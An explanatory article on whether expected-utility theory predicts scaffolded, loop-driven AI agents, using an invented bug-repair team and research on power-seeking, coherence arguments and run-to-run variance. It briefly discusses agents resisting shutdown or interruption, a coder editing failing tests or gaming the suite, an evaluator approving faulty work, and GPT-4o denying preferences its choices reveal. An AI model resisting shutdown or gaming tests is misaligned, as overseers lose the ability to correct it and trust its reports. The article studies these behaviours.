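# Predicting the behavior of composite AI agents without expected-utility theory

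## Loop-driven agents and the expected-utility model

A composite AI agent, also called a loop-driven agent, is a system in which ordinary software calls one or more language models repeatedly, and each call receives the results of earlier actions. A language model alone takes in text and produces text. In a loop with tools for searching files, running programs or browsing the web, it can fix software bugs or work through a research question over many steps without anyone approving each one. The software around the model, which engineers call the scaffold or harness, builds the model's input, runs the tools, keeps the memory and determines when to stop.

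People who deploy such a system want to predict how it will fail. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, offers a way to predict an agent's behavior by identifying what it values and believes, then working out which action best serves those values. Many arguments about dangerous AI rely on this model, but it is an awkward fit for a composite agent because no single component holds the system's objective.

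### One turn of the loop

OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail the loop in Codex, the company's coding agent. When a user makes a request, the scaffold assembles a prompt that contains general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of file and network permissions, the current working folder and, last, the request itself. It sends the prompt to the language model, which replies with either a message to the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The turn ends when the model replies with a message instead of a tool request. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

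Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, put the same cycle into three equations, which with slightly different letters are

$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad r_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, a_t, r_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of the run at step $t$, $\pi$ is the rule (in practice the language model) that turns a history into an action $a_t$, $E$ is the environment that returns a result $r_t$, and $f$ adds the action and its result to the history.

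The language model keeps no memory of its own between calls and receives only the part of the record that the scaffold selects. The equations leave this out, though it matters a good deal for prediction. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this selection central to its account of agents. The scaffold must select because every language model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can process in one call. When the history in Codex passes a set length, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter substitute, a step called compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out the risk that details needed in later steps will be lost, since it is hard to know in advance which ones those are. Anthropic's service therefore keeps a complete log outside the context window, from which the scaffold can fetch earlier events.

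Most scaffolds can also end a run regardless of the model's reply. Anthropic's 2024 engineering guide *Building effective agents* gives the common example of a maximum number of iterations.

### A team that repairs bugs

Several loops become a team when they can affect one another's inputs, for example by exchanging messages, reading and writing a shared memory, or taking instructions from a coordinating agent. Kim and colleagues describe such a system by its agents, their shared environment, the pattern of communication and the policy that coordinates them. They also note that a team loses some information because its members must compress their findings into messages, whereas a single agent has the whole history of its work in one place.

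In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a working team of this sort. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification for an application, a generator wrote the code, and an evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and graded it. The agents communicated by writing files for one another to read and answer. Before each block of work, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished.

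Suppose a smaller team repairs bugs in a company's software. The team is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. When a customer reports a bug, the planner, a language model in its own loop, reads the report and writes a short plan in a shared folder. The coder, a second instance with a different prompt, edits the program and runs the automatic test suite, an ordinary program that returns a pass or a fail for each test. Once every test passes, the reviewer, a third instance, reads the change and either approves it or writes its objections in the folder for the coder. The scaffold releases the change when the suite has passed and the reviewer has approved. If that has not happened after 40 calls to the coder, the scaffold abandons the job. The folder also holds notes on past repairs, which the planner reads at the start of each job, so an error in the notes can affect later repairs.

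### The expected-utility model

To predict this team with decision theory, one treats it as a single agent with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P_a(o)\,U(o)$$

where $P_a(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The expected-utility model describes the agent as always taking an action for which this sum is highest.

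Suppose the coder has a change ready, and the team can release it now or first run extra tests that take until tomorrow. A bug fixed today has utility 10, a bug fixed tomorrow 9, and a release that breaks the product 0. An immediate release works with probability 0.8, and a release after the extra tests works with probability 0.95 (all numbers are illustrative). Releasing now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and testing first has 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, so the team tests first. If a fix tomorrow had utility 8, testing first would have an expected utility of only 7.6, and the team would release now. The three outcomes rank in the same order in both cases, so predicting the team's choice requires knowing how far apart their utilities are as well as how they rank.

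In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern established when an agent can be described in this way, for choices between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a version of their conditions as four axioms.

1. Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, so the team can rank a one-line patch for the reported bug against a rewrite that removes a whole class of bugs but touches twelve files.
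2. Transitivity: if the team ranks the rewrite at least as high as the patch, and the patch at least as high as a warning in the manual, then it ranks the rewrite at least as high as the warning.
3. Continuity: if a fix tomorrow ranks between a broken release and a fix today, then some gamble between the broken release and the fix today is exactly as good to the team as the fix tomorrow.
4. Independence: if the team prefers the patch to the rewrite, it still does when both plans carry the same 30 percent chance (illustrative) that the customer cancels and neither gets released.

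An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if, for some utility function, the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Such preferences are called coherent in this literature. The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Continuity also provides a way to measure it. Suppose the team is indifferent between a fix tomorrow and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of a fix today and a 10 percent chance of a broken release. Then a fix tomorrow lies nine tenths of the way up the scale from a broken release to a fix today, which could be the source of the 9 above.

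The theorem describes an agent's preferences but not the mechanism that produces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports that several philosophers object that an agent may be representable by a utility function without having one, since other representations fit the same preferences. This matters less to a forecaster than to a philosopher of mind, because a representation that predicts well is useful whatever mechanism produces the behavior. But the same entry notes that expected-utility theory mispredicts what people do in many real choices, so its predictions need to be tested even for the agents it was first meant to describe.

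### What follows if the model holds

First, the model lets a forecaster expect consistent choices. With the utilities measured above and a 95 percent chance of success after the extra tests, the team will test first whenever its chance of success without them is below 85.5 percent (0.95 × 9 ÷ 10), and release at once whenever it is higher (illustrative). As long as the outcomes and probabilities are the same, the threshold must be the same at the third call and the thirtieth, and for a polite bug report and a rude one. A handful of observations could refute this strong prediction.

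The better-known predictions can be made without measuring utilities. Self-Aware Systems (2013) gives the example of a robot whose utility function counts only the chess games it wins. An unplugged robot wins no games, so being unplugged has very low utility. Maximizing expected utility therefore leads the robot to prevent it, even though its utility function assigns no value to survival itself. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general claim, which he called instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation, because these are useful for almost any goal.

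*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) derives a precise version for agents that maximize expected utility. It compares the sets of lotteries that remain open to an agent after each choice. Suppose an agent that stays in operation could, by doing nothing, still get whatever would have followed from being switched off. Staying in operation then removes no option and usually adds some, so no utility function makes it the worse choice. The same holds for free information, since an agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. The case for money or computing power is looser, because it assumes that these help with every possible end. The results suggest that the bug-repair team would run any free test, accept more calls if someone offered them, and avoid an interruption that leaves the bug in place.

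Most real choices close some options while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then settle every case without some knowledge of the agent's goals. A simple version of the proof uses four possible outcomes. One action lets the agent rule out a single outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless gets 1 from ruling out the bad one and 5/6 from the alternative. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and three worthless gets 1/3 from ruling one out and 1/2 from raising its favourite. Both agents maximize expected utility, but they choose different actions. Tarsney expects predictions based on power to be more informative for agents with a good chance at near-absolute power, which would be useful for nearly any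 goal, but a team that repairs bugs within a budget of 40 calls is far from having that chance.

An agent also may not do what would help it achieve its goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) notes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. This example counts against predicting an agent's behavior from the usefulness of a resource without knowing what else is in its utility function. It is still compatible with the expected-utility model, since a utility function can heavily penalize robbery. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise finds that getting from instrumental convergence to a catastrophic shutdown problem requires substantial additional assumptions.

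### Where the team's behavior comes from

So a forecaster needs at least the outline of the bug-repair team's actual utility function. It is hard to say where to look for one, because at least four things affect what the team does, and different people may have written each for different reasons.

Prompts have effects their authors do not foresee. The engineer at Anthropic found that describing the best designs as museum quality in the grading criteria pushed the generator's designs towards one look. The planner was prompted to be ambitious, and it expanded a one-sentence request for a game-making program into a specification with sixteen features. When the engineer left the planner out, the generator built an application with fewer features from the same kind of request.

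Training gives an agent habits that are not in any prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, tended to finish its work too early as it neared the limit of its context window. Anthropic added a workaround to the scaffold, then ran the same scaffold with the later Claude Opus 4.5 and found the habit gone. Even if the habit is described as a reasonable preference for handing in something before space runs out, nobody could have derived from the goal of building an application that one version would have this preference and the next would not. The evaluator is a harder case for the expected-utility model. In early runs it identified real faults, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. It had the information it needed, and its prompt told it at least to grade the work, and perhaps to do so strictly against the criteria, but it kept approving faulty work until the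 engineer had rewritten the prompt several times.

The stopping rule is cruder. The scaffold ends the job after 40 calls, whether the coder is one line from a solution or nowhere near one. It compares a counter with a fixed number and doesn't weigh outcomes. Raising the limit to 80 would change which bugs the team fixes and how long it persists with a bad idea, even if the prompts and language models stayed the same.

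The coder receives a pass or a fail from the test suite. If the suite has no test for the reported bug, a change that doesn't fix it can pass. The reviewer may catch this, or may take the pass as evidence that the change is correct. The outcome depends on the reviewer's prompt and training, and on whether the scaffold shows it the original bug report or only the planner's summary.

Zhang and colleagues collect figures on how much the scaffold alone can affect performance. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-repair tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent under a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent under Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Six leading models under the standard scaffold differed by only 4.9 points. These results show that a composite agent's behavior cannot be predicted from its language model alone. They do not show that the scaffold changes the agent's goals, because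 they measure success, and a better search tool can raise a score without changing what the system aims at.

The bug-repair team may still have a utility function despite these four influences. The axioms concern only the preferences that result, and a company whose departments quarrel may still buy and sell consistently. Philosophers also dispute whether sufficiently capable agents must come to satisfy the axioms. But the four influences mean that one cannot find the function by inspecting a component. If it exists, one has to infer it from how the whole team chooses.

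### What counts as a useful prediction

Engineering, the study of organizations and other fields offer alternatives to the expected-utility model. Almost any of them can explain a failure after it happens, but a framework is useful if it predicts which failure will occur, how often, or under what change. For the bug-repair team, "the coder may cut corners" is consistent with any outcome. More useful predictions would be that the coder will edit a failing test instead of the faulty code, that it will do so in about 6 of every 100 jobs, or that this rate will double if the reviewer no longer sees the test files (numbers illustrative). A week of ordinary use could show any of these to be false. Instrumental convergence, applied to this team, predicts a direction, such as a tendency to avoid interruption, but no rate.

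Kim and colleagues partly meet this standard. They ran 260 combinations of language model, task type and team structure, with the same tools, prompts and computing budget, and fitted a statistical model to the results. The model picked the best structure for 87 percent of the task configurations left out of the fit. It also showed that adding agents tended to make results worse where a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks. It predicted the scores themselves much less well, explaining about 37 percent of their variation in cross-validation, a test on data left out of the fit. Someone could use such a model with some confidence to choose between a single coding agent and a full team, but not to promise a customer a certain number of repaired bugs.

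## Testing whether a utility function describes the system

Before inferring a utility function from the bug-repair team's choices, an analyst has to limit what the function can depend on. Without such a limit, some utility function fits any record of behavior, so finding one is not evidence of anything.

### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this argument with a short construction. Let $\pi(h)$ be the action that an agent takes after the history $h$, and define

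$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent earns 1 at every step and any other way of acting earns less, so the agent maximizes this function no matter what it does. (If runs can end early, the utility must also stay at 0 after the first departure from $\pi$, because a different action that prolonged the run might otherwise earn more in total.) AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches. Its twitches maximize a function that assigns 1 to those twitches and 0 to everything else, but writing the function down requires already knowing the next twitch.

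A useful test therefore restricts the function's inputs. For the bug-repair team, the function might depend only on whether the bug is gone, on what day, and whether the release broke anything. It could not then depend on the wording of the bug report, the order in which the planner lists its options, or the number of the current call. The tester has to set this limit before looking at the data, because afterwards it is easy to explain away any inconsistency. If the team picks the patch over the rewrite on Monday and does the reverse on Tuesday, someone can always say that a rewrite on a Tuesday is a different outcome.

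When its inputs are restricted, a utility function can also compress the record of choices. A full record of which outcome the agent picks from each pair of 500 outcomes has 500 × 499 ÷ 2 = 124,750 entries, while a utility function has only 500. If those 500 numbers reproduce most of the record, they capture a real regularity. Shah's function compresses nothing because it needs an entry for every history. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that even a perfect fit does not make behavior goal-directed, and asks instead whether it is a good idea to model the agent this way. This question is more useful to a forecaster and can be answered with data.

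### The coherence argument

Some writers on AI risk think capable agents will pass any such test, because they must come to maximize expected utility.

1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless the expected-utility model describes it.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So the expected-utility model will describe sufficiently advanced agents.

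A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The usual example is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a cent to swap what it has for something it prefers. A trader can offer it three swaps that leave it with the item it started with and three cents less.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley checked the theorems that people cite for the first premise and found that none of them states it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links the expected-utility model to the four axioms. It is not about dominated strategies, and neither is the statistician Leonard Savage's version, which derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but these arguments constrain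 only beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem, from statistics, is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, which is much of what the argument needs to establish.

Completeness is the main point of dispute. An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Slightly improving one option can show which it is. If the bug-repair team is indifferent between the patch and the rewrite, adding a useful test to the patch will make the team prefer it, but if the team has a preferential gap, it may still prefer neither. Gaps violate completeness, and no utility function can represent them, because equal utilities mean indifference and unequal utilities mean preference.

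Gaps in a system's preferences seem to make it exploitable. Suppose the team has chosen the patch with the extra test, and someone offers the rewrite instead. The team has no preference between the two, so it may accept. It may then trade the rewrite for the patch without the extra test, which leaves it with something worse than it started with. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. The team would then refuse the second trade, and this would not go against its preferences, since it has none between the rewrite and the plainer patch. The proof that this policy always works assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades are coming, and that it can reason backwards from the last one.

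One defender of the coherence argument replied that an agent with no preference between two goods won't object to a swap in either direction, so a trader can use this gap in its preferences to complete a losing cycle. This does not answer the objection, because the policy forbids the last step of such a cycle. Shah largely agreed with Thornley on the mathematics but thought the complaint was about wording. A theorem of the right kind does exist for agents with complete and transitive preferences, and Shah thought the harder question was why an AI system would have preferences over outcomes at all. Another commenter pointed out that the policy replaces one assumption with several, and that an agent with a single gap hardly differs from a maximizer. Thornley accepted the first point and replied to the second that an agent can have many gaps and then behave quite differently from a maximizer.

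Thornley's policy requires a composite agent to remember what it has turned down, a practical difficulty missing from the debate. In the bug-repair team, this record is stored in the shared folder or in the coder's context window, and compaction could delete it. The team could therefore be protected from bad trades at the tenth call but not at the thirtieth. Training and competition may push agents towards coherence over time, but anyone predicting a system's near-term behavior needs to measure how it chooses now.

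### Testing choices directly

The easiest test is to offer the same choice in different words and in both orders. Suppose the planner picks the patch in 9 of 10 trials when the patch comes first and in 4 of 10 when it comes second (all numbers in these tests are illustrative). Position affects these choices more than content does, but the average of 65 percent looks like a mild preference for the patch. A planner that always took the first option would average 50 percent and look indifferent, so it is best to report the two orders separately.

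The next test is for transitivity. The evaluator asks the agent to choose between each pair of three options and counts how often the choices form a cycle. Three pairs with two possible answers each give eight patterns, two of which are cycles, so an agent that flips a coin produces cycles in 25 percent of triples. Compared with that baseline, a rate of 10 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Even a rate of zero shows only that the agent ranks the options by some criterion. A planner that always chose the plan with the shorter description would never produce a cycle, but rewording the plans could change its choices.

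Choices should also be consistent across contexts. In the earlier example, the team's threshold for running extra tests was 85.5 percent. One can measure this threshold early and late in a job, or with and without the notes on past repairs. If it drops to 70 percent in one of these contexts while the outcomes and probabilities stay the same, a single utility function cannot describe all the choices.

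A final test is to start the same job thirty times from the same state. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so some variation does not by itself refute the expected-utility model. An agent that is nearly indifferent between two plans may well alternate between them, but near-indifference is a harder explanation to accept if the agent alternates between a working release and a broken one.

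### Measuring the preferences of language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran tests of this kind on 23 language models, 18 of them open-source. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred and had it answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question, presenting the outcomes in both orders. Because there were too many pairs to test them all, they chose pairs they expected to be informative.

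They then fitted a random utility model, in which the utility of each outcome varies around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. To predict a choice between outcomes $x$ and $y$, one divides the gap between their means by the combined spread:

$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

The chance that the language model picks $x$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $d$. If the two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should pick the outcome with the higher mean about 84 percent of the time. The fitted model thus predicts which outcome the language model will pick more often and how often its answers will contradict each other.

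In the largest language models, cycles appeared in under 1 percent of triples, far below the 25 percent that coin flips would produce. The fitted utilities also predicted choices outside the fit more accurately as the language models grew. Beyond a consistent ranking, an expected-utility model requires the utility of a lottery to equal the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models came closer to meeting this requirement, even when the question left the probabilities implicit, as with a coming election. They also asked the language models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is well above chance with many paintings to choose from, but a forecaster who relied on the fitted utilities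 could still have been wrong nearly 40 percent of the time.

Other results from the same work fit less well with one fixed utility function. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Yet Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny any such preference if asked outright. They treat the pattern in the choices as its real values, but one could equally say that GPT-4o failed the rewording test. It is an open question which answer would guide an agent built on GPT-4o.

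GPT-4o also discounted delayed money hyperbolically, as people tend to do, and this kind of discounting makes preferences reverse over time. Suppose an agent divides the value of a payment *n* months away by 1 + 0.1*n* (an illustrative rate). It values $1,500 in six months at about $938, so it would rather have $1,000 now. If both payments move a year further off, their values become $536 and $455, and the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. Once the year has passed, it will prefer the $1,000 again, a reversal that a single question would not reveal.

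*Utility Engineering* is good evidence that large language models answer questions about preferences consistently, but weak evidence about a composite agent, whose choices also depend on tools, memory and other instances. The models also have to answer "A" or "B", so they cannot express a preferential gap. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the same method to preferences about education and has the same limitation.

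### Variation between runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested stability across runs, and one of their tasks used agents that act in a loop with tools. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail in the same way each time, as a system that competently pursued the wrong goal would, or in a different way each time. To find out, they split the error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

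Bias is the distance between the target and the average result over repeated runs. Variance measures how widely individual runs scatter around that average. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error, so a value of 0 means the system makes the same error every time, and a value of 1 means its errors cancel out on average. Statisticians usually estimate these quantities by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and repeated the task, usually at least 30 times.

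The experiments covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken. The tasks included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions; MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark; and 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, each limited to 250 messages and one hour. The models also answered questions about their own inclinations, such as whether they would accept disconnection. On one such question, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt. That question was among the most variable in the set, but instrumental convergence predicts a firm preference on this kind of choice.

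The clearest result is that, in every setting, error incoherence was higher for tasks on which the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Such tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared runs of the same task, splitting them at the median length. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer runs had about the same success rate but much higher error incoherence. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved its accuracy and slightly lowered error incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short runs.

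Averaging several answers helped more. With o4-mini on GPQA, it reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers averaged but left the bias unchanged. A coding agent can often do this by working on copies of a program, but an agent can't average over emails it has already sent.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their error incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though this last trend was noisy. Results for the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families were broadly similar, except that Llama 3 did not show the rise on hard MMLU questions. The work also includes an earlier survey, which asked five people to rank 60 animals, people, institutions and AI models by intelligence and six other people to rank them by coherence. Entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The survey question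 defined coherence in several ways at once, including how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behavior and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A large company might do badly by the first definition and well by the second.

The researchers also built a small system in which they knew the goal exactly. They generated 20,000 paths of a simple optimizer moving towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions, and trained transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) to predict its next step. The transformers had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each one then generated its own paths from 4,096 starting points, using each step it produced as input for the next. Larger transformers ended nearer the target, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that these models learned the right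 objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The models chose each step deterministically, so the variance came from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same one.

### How to read error incoherence

A simple case shows how easily one can misread the measure. Score a run 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and suppose that the agent fails with probability $p$. The average score is $1-p$ and the target is 1, so the squared bias is $p^2$. The variance is $p(1-p)$ and the total error is $p^2 + p(1-p) = p$. Error incoherence is therefore

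$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p} = 1-p,$$

which is just the success rate. An agent that fails 90 percent of its runs scores 0.1, and one that fails 10 percent scores 0.9. The second agent is more reliable, and its higher score says nothing about whether it has a goal.

The measures in *The Hot Mess of AI* also take account of which wrong answer a model gives on multiple-choice questions. One of them is the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's answer and the correct one. The next table shows this score for a question with four options when the model gives a single answer each time.

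| Failure rate | Error incoherence if the model always gives the same wrong answer | Error incoherence if it spreads its errors evenly over three wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.93 |

The measure separates a consistent misconception from guessing when the failure rate is 90 percent, but hardly does so when it is 10 percent. Hägele and colleagues used a different formula for their main results, based on the probabilities the model assigns to the options, and found the same trends with the Brier score.

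For SWE-bench, they applied the yes/no calculation to each unit test and then combined the tests. Suppose two coders each fail half of all tests on average. One always fails the same half, so every test has $p$ equal to 0 or 1, and its error incoherence is 0. The other fails every test half the time and scores 0.5. Running the first coder again never helps, while running the second again gives it an even chance of passing any given test it failed before. But the score cannot exceed one minus the average failure rate, so an agent that fails 90 percent of its tests cannot score above 0.1, however erratic it is.

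Within each column of the table, a higher failure rate lowers error incoherence. Harder questions have higher failure rates, so the failure rate alone cannot explain why incoherence rises on longer questions. It could partly explain the finding on scale, because larger models fail less often, and that alone raises incoherence. On the hardest questions, the larger Qwen3 models may look more incoherent partly because they are better. On easy questions, incoherence fell even though the models improved, which suggests that their remaining errors were more consistent. Some of these errors might be mistakes in the answer key, which the calculation assumes is correct. A better model would "fail" such a question every time.

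### Objections and replies

Critics objected mainly to the word "incoherence", which the work first used without qualification. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0 for incoherence, so it counts as perfectly coherent. A very capable model whose tiny error is nearly all variance scores close to 1. In games such as poker, the best strategy is partly random, so a perfect player would vary from one run to the next. Error incoherence therefore differs from violating the four axioms. An agent can have cyclic preferences and act on them identically in every run, or maximize expected utility and choose at random between options it values equally.

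Another objection is that the extra variation in long runs may be a property of the question. For many questions, a short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the answers, while a longer chain could plausibly reach any of them. The experiment does not rule this out, even though the researchers compared runs of the same question with similar accuracy. Length can still help predict which runs will be inconsistent, but cutting the coder's reasoning short might not make it more consistent.

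Critics also objected that the abstract emphasized the cases in which larger models were more incoherent. In the Gemma 3 family, by contrast, error incoherence on MMLU fell as models got larger for four of the five groups of questions. The critics also said that a small model in the bowl experiment misses the target because it lacks ability, which reveals little about a capable model with the wrong goal.

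Members of the team conceded that the term had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues use the term "error incoherence" and call its relationship with intelligence inconsistent. They add that the method needs a well-defined target, so it can reveal little about open-ended or hidden goals. They still defend the result on length as their most robust finding. One of them also argued that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but do little to influence how it divides into bias and variance, so it is worth measuring what the remaining failures look like. That seems right, though the researchers themselves note that bias may dominate if training rewards the wrong thing. For example, a coder that learns to satisfy the test suite without fixing bugs could do so in every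 run.

### When to use the expected-utility model

The expected-utility model is worth using for a whole system if a utility function fitted to some of the system's choices predicts its other choices better than a simpler rule does. For the bug-repair team, one could, for example, record 300 choices between releasing and testing further, fit utilities for the permitted outcomes to 200 of them, and predict the other 100. Those 100 should include reworded reports, both orders of presentation, early and late calls, and repeated runs. The simpler rule could be that the team will do whatever it has done most often. If that rule predicted 75 choices correctly, the model would be useful for the whole team if the utilities predicted 90, but would add almost nothing if they predicted 76.

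When the whole team fails this test, a single component may still pass. The planner might choose consistently between patches and rewrites, while the coder's persistence depends on how full its context window is. A forecaster can then use utilities to predict the plan and another model to predict whether the team carries it out. If no component passes, the forecaster should drop the expected-utility model for that system, even if some function fits its past behavior. The limit of 40 calls needs no test because it is written in the scaffold's code.

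Passing the test shows only that the utility function describes the kinds of choice tested. Utilities fitted to the team's choices about releases and delays do not show whether it would resist an interruption, so some of the trials have to include one.

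## Modelling one agent loop as a feedback controller

A forecaster who cannot fit a utility function to the bug-repair team can still ask what its loop does to an error. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, addresses this kind of question. A controller compares a measurement with a set-point, the value or condition it should maintain, and acts to reduce the difference. It then measures again, so the result of each action influences the next, a circular process called feedback. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made feedback the basis of a new field, cybernetics, in 1948, as Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) recount in *When control meets large language models*.

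### Writing the loop down

The coder and its tests fit this scheme as follows.

| Part | Meaning | In the coder's loop |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything that affects what happens next | The program, the coder's context window and the shared folder |
| Set-point | The condition to hold | Every test passes |
| Sensor | What measures the state | The test suite |
| Error signal | The gap between measurement and set-point | The list of failing tests |
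| Controller | What turns the error signal into an action | The language model and the scaffold |
| Action | What changes the state | An edit to the program |
| Disturbance | A change from outside the loop | A colleague updates a shared library |
| Delay | The time between an error and its correction | The time the suite takes, plus any calls the coder makes before running it |

Researchers disagree about which part of the agent is the controller. Zhang and colleagues say it is the scaffold. A language model alone is "open loop", meaning that it produces output without receiving feedback on the result. The scaffold closes the loop by running the tests and putting their results in the next prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery from errors is a property of the scaffold, and that a better language model makes fewer errors but does not improve the response to them.

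The argument that model and scaffold form one closed loop is convincing, but the conclusion about recovery is too strong. Some language models improve their answers when asked to revise them, while others make them worse under the same procedure. It is safer to treat the model and scaffold together as the controller and the program as the thing they control. A forecaster then has to repeat the measurements whenever the model or the scaffold changes.

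### Stability, overshoot, oscillation and lag

A loop is stable if it does not let errors grow. If the coder's edits take the number of failing tests from 12 to 7, 3, 1 and 0, the loop is stable, but if each repair breaks more than it fixes and the count goes from 3 to 5 to 9, it is not (all numbers illustrative). Zhang and colleagues define stability formally as

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t] \le V(s_t),$$

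where $V$ is the distance between the state $s_t$ and the states that satisfy the goal. In words, the expected distance never increases from one step to the next. This definition can mislead if $V$ is the number of failing tests. A coder that submits the same faulty program forever satisfies it, while a coder that temporarily breaks twenty tests during a successful rewrite does not. It works better over a stretch of several steps.

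Overshoot is a correction that goes too far. For example, if the reviewer objects that the program accepts impossible dates, the coder might add a check so strict that it also rejects real ones. In an oscillation, the loop alternates between two states. The coder might add a lock to stop two users from overwriting each other's files, remove it when a speed test fails, and then add it again when a test for overwriting fails.

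*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) measured overshoot and oscillation on 440 reasoning tasks with GPT-4, a much older OpenAI model. When a prompt simply asked the model to reconsider, it overshot on 22.7 percent of tasks and oscillated on 14.5 percent. With the paper's controller, which identified the type of error, asked for a specific repair and could restore an earlier answer, those rates fell to 8.2 and 3.6 percent, and final accuracy rose from 61.2 to 79.8 percent. The accuracy figures are the better evidence, because the overshoot count relies on the same error detector that triggers the controller to restore an earlier answer.

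Lag is the delay before a correction takes effect. *When to Intervene?* (2026) traces a web agent using an airline's site. At step 3, the agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the site's departure field. It typed the airport code there at step 4, recognized the problem at step 5, and reopened the site at step 8. Zhang and colleagues start counting lag when something detects the anomaly, which would leave out the first two steps of this delay.

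Lag can turn a sensible correction into an oscillation. Suppose an agent manages a website's servers, but its readings are one step old. The site is eight servers short, so the agent adds eight. The next reading still shows the old shortage, so it adds eight more. If the agent always corrects the full amount it reads, the site will go from eight servers short to the right number, then eight over for two steps, then right, then eight short for two steps, and the cycle will repeat indefinitely. If it corrects only half the amount, the shortage goes 8, 4, 0, −2, −2, −1, 0 and stays within one server of the target after that. Corrections larger than the reading would make the swings grow. Each decision looks reasonable given the latest reading, so a forecaster who examined them one at a time would miss the oscillation.

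### When another round of self-correction helps

Many scaffolds ask a language model to check and revise its own work. A model with two states, correct and incorrect, shows when this is worthwhile. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, $c$ the chance that a round of revision fixes an incorrect answer, and $e$ the chance that it spoils a correct one. After the round, the correct answers are those that survived revision plus those that it fixed:

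$$a' = a(1-e) + (1-a)c.$$

The change in accuracy is $(1-a)c - ae$, which is positive only if

$$\frac{c}{e} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

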